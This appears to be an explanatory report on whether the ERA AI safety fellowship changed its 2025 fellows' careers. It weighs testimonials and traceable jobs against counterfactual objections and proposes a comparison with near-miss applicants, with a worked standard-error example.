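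The same caution applies to project titles that sound like paper titles, such as Ratnam's "DELTA", a method for finding differences between language models. No public paper appears to match the listed projects of Ratnam, Puria Radmard, Jasmijn Remmers or Brandon Sayler. They may have published under other titles or produced something other than a paper, or they may still be working on their projects. Slater's paper appeared more than nine months after the fellowship ended.

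## Did the fellowship make a difference to its fellows?

Kyle O'Brien probably owes his current job to ERA, and his employer says the same. The evidence for the other 29 fellows is weaker. Several have good positions in AI safety, but they might have got them without the fellowship.

### What fellows say

In December 2026, ERA's alumni page carried 12 testimonials, three of them from 2025 and all unnamed. One fellow credits ERA with "a big counterfactual impact on Deep Ignorance", the paper on filtering training data, and on how its authors promoted it. Advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows persuaded this fellow to focus on reaching people at the leading AI companies. Another fellow writes that the summer "condensed years of growth into months" and gave them the contacts and momentum to stay in the field. A third is grateful for lasting connections.

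ERA chose these testimonials, so they may leave out doubts that 2025 fellows had. At least two of the older testimonials come word for word from six alumni profiles that ERA posted in 2023. In one of those profiles, Charlie Harrison, who had studied protests against AI, praised the fellowship but was "unsure whether I will continue working in this area". The alumni page does not include his doubts.

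The testimonial about "Deep Ignorance" is almost certainly O'Brien's, since he was the 2025 fellow who led the paper. It is the most believable of the three because it describes a specific effect that fits the dates. O'Brien (2025) wrote on Bluesky in June that he would study data filtering at ERA, so he had chosen his subject before he arrived. The paper came out on 12 August, in the seventh week of the fellowship, when ERA could still influence whom the authors told about it.

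At the end of October, O'Brien called the fellowship "my gateway into pursuing AGI safety research full-time", though he had already been doing that since he lost his job at Microsoft. He may have meant that ERA made it possible to continue. In the same post, he encouraged people to apply to ERA and said he would be a research manager there that winter. The two strongest endorsements from 2025 both seem to come from him.

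### Where they went next

Some fellows had arranged their next steps before ERA could have had much effect on their plans. ERA's roster already listed James Zhang's scholarship at Tsinghua University and the master's degree he would then take at Princeton. Dennis Murphy was due to start at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons and energy laboratory, and to take up a predoctoral fellowship on grand strategy. Oskar Galeev had a cybersecurity fellowship for 2026. Most of the students had degrees to return to.

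Five fellows have later positions that can be traced through their own pages or those of their employers:

| Fellow | Before the fellowship | During or after it |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien | Microsoft, then a contract with EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute | Geodesic Research; planned to be an ERA research manager |
| Puria Radmard | Doctoral student, co-leading a research team at Meridian | Co-founder of Geodesic Research |
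| Jake Charnock | Master's degree at Cambridge | MATS fellow, GovAI research scholar, ERA research manager |
| Jacob Schaal | AI policy work, master's degree in economics | King's College London, Windfall Trust, ERA research manager |
| Christina Krawec | Nuclear safeguards, own consultancy | ERA research manager |

O'Brien's job at Geodesic is better evidence of the fellowship's effect than his praise is. Geodesic, a Cambridge non-profit, studies how to make models safer by changing what they learn early in training. In a request for seed funding, it wrote that he "joined Geodesic through the ERA fellowship", and in its public announcement it credits ERA with connecting him and Nathalie Kirch, a 2024 fellow, to the rest of the team. O'Brien had come to England for the fellowship, so without it he would have been much less likely to meet this group, though he might still have found work in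 AI safety. In September 2026, he still described himself as building Geodesic.

ERA deserves less credit for Geodesic's existence. Radmard founded it in July 2025, during the fellowship, with Cameron Tice, a former ERA research manager. The two already had project grants of $210,000 from Open Philanthropy and $124,660 from the UK AI Security Institute. Radmard also had other ways to recruit in Cambridge, and met another future colleague at a talk hosted by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. The fellowship could still have influenced his decision to pause his doctorate and join full time, which part of the seed money was meant to fund, but Geodesic doesn't credit ERA with that decision.

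The other three all work for ERA, whose three research managers for AI governance in December 2026 were all 2025 fellows. ERA evidently thought well of their work, but a job with the programme itself shows less about fellows' prospects than a job with an outside employer. ERA may still have helped Krawec change fields, since she came from nuclear safeguards and her fellowship project was about applying them to AI. But her biography already listed AI policy among her specialities.

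Charnock also found positions elsewhere. He was a fellow at MATS, a 12-week research programme in Berkeley, where he, Moreno and colleagues worked on what AI companies should disclose about models they use internally. In November 2026, the *Team* page of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) listed him as a research scholar. His ERA project had given him a published paper on a closely related subject and a co-author at GovAI, Aidan Homewood, both of which could have helped him get these positions. But he had also done MATS by the time he joined GovAI, and nobody outside the hiring process could tell how much each programme counted.

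The January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues lists Charnock and O'Brien as affiliated with ERA, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were on its staff. Authors often list the institution where they did the research, although O'Brien's planned winter job could also explain his affiliation.

Schaal continued to work on the subject of his ERA paper. In June 2026, AI Frontiers' *Jacob Schaal* described him as an economist studying AI's effects on the labour market, who held a research position at King's and co-edited a briefing on AI economics at the Windfall Trust. His earlier policy work had been mainly on EU regulation, so the fellowship may have helped him change direction, though his economics degree would also have inclined him towards the subject.

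These five aren't a representative sample, because people who publish or work for ERA are easier to trace. Some of the other 25 may have done just as well. ERA's alumni page is little help. As late as December 2026, its list of 27 people in AI safety jobs included none of the 2025 fellows. That doesn't mean they did badly, because the list is unreliable. It omits three people whom ERA employs, and it places Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at GovAI, while a profile on the same page lists her at Microsoft.

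### The argument over alumni careers

In 2024, ERA had already cited its alumni's careers to defend its decision to fund only AI research. It called their success "a more crucial factor" than its partners in Cambridge and pointed out that four of six featured alumni had gone on to AI safety projects. These appear to be the six alumni it profiled in 2023, with a warning that the profiles were neither proof of its impact nor a representative sample. ERA picked the six itself, so the ratio is weak evidence about alumni in general.

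Moritz von Knebel and the former research manager for climate change replied in the comments under ERA's announcement. They were comparing AI fellows with fellows in other fields, a year before the 2025 cohort, but some of their objections also apply to it.

Von Knebel recalled that the AI fellows had been significantly more senior on average than those in other fields, some with several years of work experience. In 2025 there was no other field for comparison, but experience still matters when judging individual careers. O'Brien, Radmard, Schaal and Krawec had all done substantial professional or research work before they arrived. Only Charnock, who had just finished a master's degree, looks much like a beginner for whom a first fellowship might be decisive.

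He also objected that there had been more AI fellows, so one would expect more successes. The climate manager said there had been only seven climate fellows in total, five of them the previous summer, and that perhaps three of those five had been available for work for more than three months. ERA's current alumni list has a similar weakness, because it names only 27 of the more than 200 people ERA says it has supported, and readers can't tell what the rest are doing. For 2025, the careers of five of the 30 fellows can be traced, which gives a minimum number of successes rather than a success rate.

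The growth in AI jobs is harder to assess. Von Knebel thought it made alumni look more successful, but conceded that an influx of applicants partly offset this. Competition has since become severe in at least part of the field. GovAI's job advert *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* reports nearly 20,000 applications a year for its fellowship, which has just over 100 participants. But new money created some of the jobs that 2025 fellows took. Geodesic hired O'Brien with seed funding from a philanthropic fund, and ERA now employs 16 research managers across its programmes. An equally able fellow in an earlier year, when there was less funding, might not have found a job.

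The most serious objection was that many fellows would have entered AI safety anyway. The climate manager knew of rejected applicants who had done something similar. The objection applies strongly to the half or so of the 2025 cohort who already had experience in the field, and is weakest for people like Krawec, whose main career had been elsewhere. The climate manager similarly thought ERA might change the careers of fellows in the other risk fields more, though less predictably, because they had often been less committed to existential risk beforehand.

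There was also an argument about what counts as a difference. If a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone almost as good, the fellowship has changed the fellow's life but done little for AI safety. Charnock's position at GovAI, for example, could be valuable to him but add little to GovAI's research if the next candidate was nearly as strong.

Von Knebel said that helping his fellows find work after the fellowship might have been the most impactful thing he did at ERA. But he objected that their careers could not support the comparison ERA was making.

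### What a fair test would compare

A better test would be to compare the accepted fellows with the applicants who narrowly missed a place. The two groups would have similar ability and motivation, so later differences would be easier to attribute to the fellowship. ERA already knows who is in each group, because it interviews candidates and chooses between them. After two years, say, it could check how many people in each group worked on AI safety and what they had produced. It would have to count jobs at ERA separately, because its own fellows are especially likely to get them.

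Many applicants who narrowly missed a place would go to MATS, GovAI or a similar programme. The test is still valid, because ERA's counterfactual impact on a fellow who could have done the same is only what it adds beyond that alternative.

ERA makes offers as applications arrive, which is more of a problem because there is no single cut-off score. But this could also provide useful comparisons, since someone who would have got in earlier but applied after most places had gone may be very similar to the people who took those places. Random selection among borderline candidates would give an even cleaner comparison, if ERA were willing to do it.

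One summer is also too small. Suppose that 24 of 30 fellows were working in AI safety two years later, against 18 of 30 near misses. The difference is 20 percentage points, which would be a large effect. Its standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 0.115

or 11.5 points. The usual 95% range would therefore run from about −3 to +43 points, and ERA couldn't rule out that it had made no difference. With 120 people in each group, the same proportions would give a range of about 9 to 31 points. ERA would need to combine roughly four editions and persuade most of the rejected applicants to reply.

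In 2023, ERA said it was conducting an evaluation of its impact and "might publish it in the future". It does not seem to have done so. It is less clear whether Open Philanthropy has evaluated the fellowship. Open Philanthropy presumably considered ERA's results before funding it again, but a renewed grant doesn't show what the funder compared them with.

Other programmes have published more evidence of their effect on fellows. About 90% of GovAI's fellows say the fellowship was much more valuable for their careers than what they would otherwise have done, and its alumni estimate that it increased their impact by around 40%. These figures rely on fellows' guesses about what would have happened without the fellowship, and GovAI mentions no comparison group, but they at least come from surveys rather than a few chosen quotations.

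Future Academy, another fellowship programme, went further by reporting a total cost of $229,726, or about $10,000 for each career contribution that it expected would not have happened otherwise. It also tried to assess a control group, though it warned that its conclusions could easily change within six months. Its cost of about $11,000 per fellow implies around 21 fellows, fewer than ERA had in 2025, so a small programme can attempt this kind of evaluation even if the result is imprecise.
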